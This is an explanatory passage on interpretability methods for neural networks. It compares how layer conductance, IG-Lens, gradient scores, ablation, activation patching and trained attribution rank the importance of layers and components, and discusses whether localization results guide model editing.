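Vision-language models match pictures with text. *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute values to predict which of many such models will do best on a new task, given a few unlabelled photographs from it. The method finds older tasks that use each model's image network in a similar way, and predicts the new ranking from the models' known rankings on those tasks.

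For block i, which has n<sub>i</sub> output units, the score on an image x is

$$g_i(x)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in i}\big|\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)\big|$$

Averaging over a task's images gives one number per block, v<sub>i</sub>, and the list of these numbers is the task's profile. A block's output here is a full cut, so without the absolute values the profile would contain only differences in width. The distance from a target task τ to an older task σ is

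$$D(\tau\to\sigma)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{|v_{\tau,i}-v_{\sigma,i}|}{v_{\tau,i}}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weights α<sub>i</sub> sum to 1 and are larger for blocks with high scores on the target task. They come from a softmax over the target's profile, rescaled to length 1. With two blocks and the softmax at its ordinary setting, a target profile of (2, 1) is 0.31 away from an older profile of (1, 1). Swapping the two tasks makes the distance 0.5. Yang and colleagues want this asymmetry because an older task can cover everything a new one needs without the reverse being true.

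Width matters less here than in a ranking of layers, because each fraction compares a block with itself. But width does affect the weights α<sub>i</sub>, which compare different blocks. In a standard ResNet, each stage has half as many units as the one before, so if two consecutive stages have the same absolute total, the later one has twice the mean and receives a larger weight.

Without labels there is no class score, so Yang and colleagues compute conductance for the length of the image's embedding, the vector that represents the image. Models of this kind usually compare an image with a caption by the angle between their embeddings, which does not depend on length. High conductance for a block therefore doesn't show that the block helped to classify the image.

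On 48 models and 21 datasets, the method improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 14.7 per cent over SWAB, an earlier method based on written descriptions of the tasks. The direct evidence that the profiles capture similarity between tasks is weaker. In five models, the correlation between the distance between two tasks' profiles and the gap in the model's accuracy on those tasks was 0.01 to 0.13, compared with −0.13 to 0.03 for distances based on text. The profiles may be good enough to help choose a model, but they measure how similar two tasks are and don't show which block matters most for either task.

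### Word positions within each layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, compare word positions instead of layers. They add up the conductances of all the hidden numbers at position s in layer ℓ, and divide by the layer's total:

$$\tilde C_\ell(s)=\frac{C_\ell(s)}{\sum_t C_\ell(t)}$$

At a full cut, the denominator is F(x) − F(x′) in every layer, so this step divides all the layers by the same number. It loses no information about the relative size of layers, because their totals were already equal.

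They moved a window of ten words through eight texts, one word at a time, so that the same words passed through every position. The models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, and the output was the score for the next word. In early layers, the last two positions received 30 to 40 per cent of the credit, compared with 20 per cent under an even split. Their share rose with depth until, in the final layer, almost all the credit went to the last word. Scrambling the words hardly changed the profiles, which correlated above 0.99 with those from ordinary text.

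Rahimi and colleagues describe this as a recency bias that grows with depth. The end point arises because these models predict the next word from the last token's final hidden state alone. The rise before it is partly due to attention moving information to that token. If the output is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, and attention copies x<sub>1</sub> into the second position, the two positions score 1 and 1 before the copy and 0 and 2 after it, although the first word still contributes half the output. The scores therefore show where the evidence is stored at each depth, and a high score for the last position in a deep layer does not mean that the last word supplied that evidence.

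They also found that words such as "the" and "of" received relatively more credit near the end of the window, while nouns, verbs and other content words received relatively more at the beginning. The movement of information does not explain this difference so easily.

### IG-Lens and the depth of a prediction

The third approach gives each layer a share of a single total. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, starts from the logit lens, an older technique that applies a language model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives f(h), the probability of the chosen word if the model stopped there. For a list of chosen layers L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and so on, the score is

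$$\mathrm{IG}_{L_j}=f(h_{L_j})-f(h_{L_{j-1}})$$

and the first layer on the list is compared with a baseline, the average hidden state over the sentence. When one adds up the scores, each intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only f at the final layer minus f at the baseline remains.

Nguyen derives the formula by integrating the gradient of f along a straight line from one hidden state to the next. By completeness, this integral equals the difference between the values of f at the two ends, so the path does not affect the scores. The default version of IG-Lens does not compute gradients.

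These are the scores for four of the tokens in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model's tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into two tokens. The scores for layer 16, the last layer, were calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
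| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The word "capital" was predictable by layer 12, but the name of the city became predictable only in the last two layers. Layer 12's score of 0.959 covers everything from the baseline up to that layer, because layer 12 is the first on the list. Adding layer 6 to the list could move most of that score to layer 6 without any change to the model.

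IG-Lens shows at which layer the final output step could first have produced the word. Nguyen states that it leaves out whatever a layer contributes through later layers. If an early layer retrieves "Vietnam" and a later one turns it into "Hanoi", the early layer scores about zero for "Hanoi" even if the answer would be wrong without it. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the layer where a word first becomes predictable lowers the word's probability more than removing other layers does, but reports no results.

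### Gradients against ablation on two small tasks

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a simpler gradient score in this way. Ye trained transformers to reverse or sort short lists of numbers. Each had four layers, with four attention heads and an MLP per layer, making 20 components to rank. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven, which the networks could handle only part of the time. Ye trained ten networks per task from different random starting points, but kept only nine for reversing because one never reached usable accuracy.

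The gradient score of component i is the size of the gradient of the loss L with respect to some of its weights W<sub>i</sub>, averaged over 50 batches of lists and adjusted for the number of weights N<sub>i</sub>:

$$G_i=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{b=1}^{50}\frac{\lVert\nabla_{W_i}L_b\rVert}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

Ye compared the ranking by G with the fall in accuracy after replacing each component's output with its average or with zero.

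| Task | Rank correlation, average output | Range over networks | Rank correlation, zero output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 | 0.34 |

On sorting, the gradient and ablation rankings differed systematically by layer. Gradients ranked 21 of the 40 heads in layer 1 (counting from 0) at least six places higher than ablation did, and 17 of the 40 heads in layer 3 at least six places lower. The average gradient was more than three times as large in layer 1 as in layer 3.

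This size difference is partly arbitrary. An attention head multiplies its input by one set of weights and the result by another. Doubling the first set and halving the second leaves the network's function unchanged, but halves the gradients of the first and doubles those of the second. Comparing internal influence across layers has the same problem. Conductance and gradient times activation do not have it, and Ye tested neither. The result is a reason for caution about gradient size, which engineers often use to decide which parts of a network to delete, but it shows less about attribution methods that account for the activations.

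### When one layer can replace another

In the sorting networks, removing a single component whose importance gradients had overestimated lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing all such components at once lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, the single removals did not lower accuracy, while the joint removal lowered it from 73 per cent to zero.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single removals predict, but that figure compares removing several components with removing one. The ten networks contained 35 overrated heads in total, so if the effects simply added up, the joint removal would cause a loss of about 11 points. The actual damage is nearer to four times that, which is still a large excess and means that these components could substitute for one another.

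It also makes it less clear which ranking was wrong. Ye removed the two most overrated components from each sorting network and, separately, the two most underrated. Removing the overrated components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points and removing the underrated ones lowered it by 13.9, although the results varied a great deal between networks. On this test, the components with large gradients did matter more. In the reversing networks they mattered less, as removing the overrated components lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and removing the underrated ones lowered it by 36.4.

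Replacing a layer's activation can hide that layer's contribution. Suppose an early layer computes a = x, a later one computes b = 2·ReLU(0.5x − a), and the output is a + b. At x = 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so the early layer supplies the whole output. Setting a to zero raises b to 1, and the output does not change.

| Output at the input | Gradient times activation of a | Drop when a is set to 0 | Drop when both are set to 0 |
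|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, where b replaces a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a + b, 1), with a = b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the gradient gives the early layer full credit and ablation gives it none. The gradient correctly describes what happened on this input but poorly predicts what would happen without the layer. The second row is the capped sum from earlier, with its two units now in different layers, and here the gradient gives no credit either. Redundancy can therefore make a gradient look too high or too low by the standard of ablation, while ablating one layer at a time understates the layer's role in both cases.

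### Removing an activation and restoring it

Activation patching can run in two directions. Inserting an activation from a corrupted input into a clean run shows how much of the original behaviour disappears, while inserting the clean activation into the corrupted run shows how much comes back. The two tests give opposite results for the product and the capped sum. In both functions below, the units are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

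| Output | Loss after corrupting z<sub>1</sub> | Recovery after restoring z<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 0 |
| min(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A ranking based only on corruption will therefore miss redundant parts, and a ranking based only on restoration will miss parts that work together.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, require attention heads to do well on removal and recovery. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, prompts that contained different numbers of the letters B and C, and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. Call this change Δ. If it shrinks to Δ<sub>abl</sub> after they set some heads to zero, and if inserting those heads' average outputs from the opposite prompts moves the preference by Γ, the scores are

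$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|},\qquad \text{recovery}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Suppose Δ is 2. If 0.5 remains after ablation, removal is 0.75. If patching moves the preference by 3, recovery is only 0.5 because the patch overshoots.

When all the Bs came first in the prompt, one head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on recovery. When all the Cs came first, even 12 heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76. In three of the four orderings tested, choosing heads for both scores instead of by sensitivity alone raised recovery by 0.08 to 0.11 but lowered removal by 0.02 to 0.05.

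They also prove a bound that connects the tests to attribution. Each head contributes directly to the difference between the two answers' scores. Let A be the total change in the chosen heads' direct contributions between the two kinds of prompt. The effects of removing and of patching the heads each differ from A by at most ε, the amount by which the rest of the network changes in response to the intervention. Nothing guarantees that ε is small. In the example where b replaces a, A is 1 and the effect of removal is 0, so ε is at least 1 and the bound is useless.

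### Attribution and patching on the same prompts

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used both attribution and patching to find which layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 determine its choice when a prompt offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0. The attribution method was a form of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path.

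In patching experiments on 71 pairs of prompts, attention in layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 ranked clearly above the other components. Attribution on the same kind of prompts highlighted attention in layers 19 to 24 and, most strongly among the MLPs, layer 31. The results conflicted for attention in layer 25. Its strongly negative attribution score for recovery suggested that restoring it would push the model towards the wrong choice, but in the patching experiment its recovery was higher than its disruption. The sizes of the scores were not comparable either. Attribution scores for the residual stream reached several hundred, while patching scores for recovery reach at most about 1, which corresponds to the whole difference between the prompts. Attribution was useful here for finding candidates for patching, which is also how Rios-Sialer and colleagues recommend using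 it.

Corrupting the stream in layers 20 to 23 did much more damage than restoring it repaired. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of redundancy. The table for the product and the capped sum supports the opposite interpretation, since we would expect a large loss and little recovery from parts that the model needs together.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same model whether goals were short-term or long-term, using 160 pairs such as cooking dinner and becoming a top chef. They replaced the residual stream at the last token only, using its value from the other prompt in the pair. The replacement had no measurable effect before layer 20, but by layer 27 it recovered at least 80 per cent of the difference between the answers. Replacing the stream at every token would have recovered all of the difference at any layer, because everything the later layers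 use would then come from the other prompt. This is the intervention's version of the equal-totals rule. The rise between layers 20 and 27 therefore shows where the information reaches the last token, and earlier layers may have already computed the answer at other tokens.

Three methods with different weaknesses agreed more closely in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of Gemma3-27B. Researchers added a vector representing a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It said yes 39.0 per cent of the time. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection lowered this to 24.2 per cent, the largest drop for any layer. The same MLP was the only component that significantly raised detection when the researchers copied its activations into a run without an injection.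 Layer attribution also ranked it first among the MLPs.

Removing whole attention layers had almost no effect on detection. The researchers leave open whether this means that attention matters little or that other layers compensate. They also found a case inside the MLPs where attribution failed. They used transcoders, separate networks that break an MLP's computation into more interpretable features, and scored each feature by how much it directly favoured "Yes" over "No". Removing the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" did not meaningfully change how often the model detected the injection. Removing the features that most favoured "No" lowered detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Detection fell because these features become less active when there is an injection, and removing them here meant returning them to their usual activity.

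### The cost of testing every combination

Removing components in every combination would answer most questions about redundancy, but n components have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. That is about a million for Ye's small networks, which have 20 components, and about 69 billion for Qwen3-4B, even counting each of its 36 layers as a single component.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by training the ranking itself. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k components with the highest scores, and blends the other components' activations with their activations on a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to preserve the model's original answer. Because k varies, the method learns one ordering that should work for both small and large sets. The scores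 reflect joint effects, since many components change at once.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. The score measures how strongly the kept components favour the right answer, averaged over sets of increasing size and scaled so that the complete model scores 1. The selected components therefore favour the right answer several times as strongly as the whole model does, presumably because the selection leaves out components that oppose it. Arora and Acharya's team recognise that the score has no upper limit, and add a second measure based on how few components are enough to keep the answer. The method also did well on this measure, although Integrated Gradients matched or slightly beat it for some types of component.

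They also compared the rankings from different methods. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the trained method did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Single interventions and the stronger gradient methods gave rankings mostly similar to the trained method's. Someone who uses a simple gradient score to compare layers should therefore be most careful with the MLPs.

### Finding a layer and editing it

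A correct ranking may still be a poor guide to where to change a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on facts stored in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Earlier researchers had located facts by causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject, restores the activations of one layer at a time, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They had then changed facts by editing MLP weights in the layers with the strongest tracing results.

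Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results for a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit when replacing that fact with a new one. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were somewhat related to edit success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Tracing measures whether restoring a layer's activations is enough to bring back an answer that the model has already learned. An edit instead has to add a new answer to the stream, and it can do so at any layer, as long as later layers carry the answer to the output.

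In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argued that the method of localisation matters. They studied the steps of the computation to identify the components that look up a fact. Edits to these components held up better under rephrasing and retraining than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. Wang and Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), found a case in which optimised edits at random places worked as well as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

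The experiments on Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the model's preference for short-term or long-term options from its activations. The classifiers were most accurate in layer 26, at 99.2 per cent. Adding a vector to the stream to change the preference worked best in layers 19 to 22, where it raised the odds of the long-term option by a factor of up to 3.4. It was much less effective from layer 23 onwards, including in layer 24, whose attention step had ranked first in the patching experiment. The preference may have been easiest to change a few layers before it was easiest to detect because a vector added before that attention step can still influence what the attention heads do.
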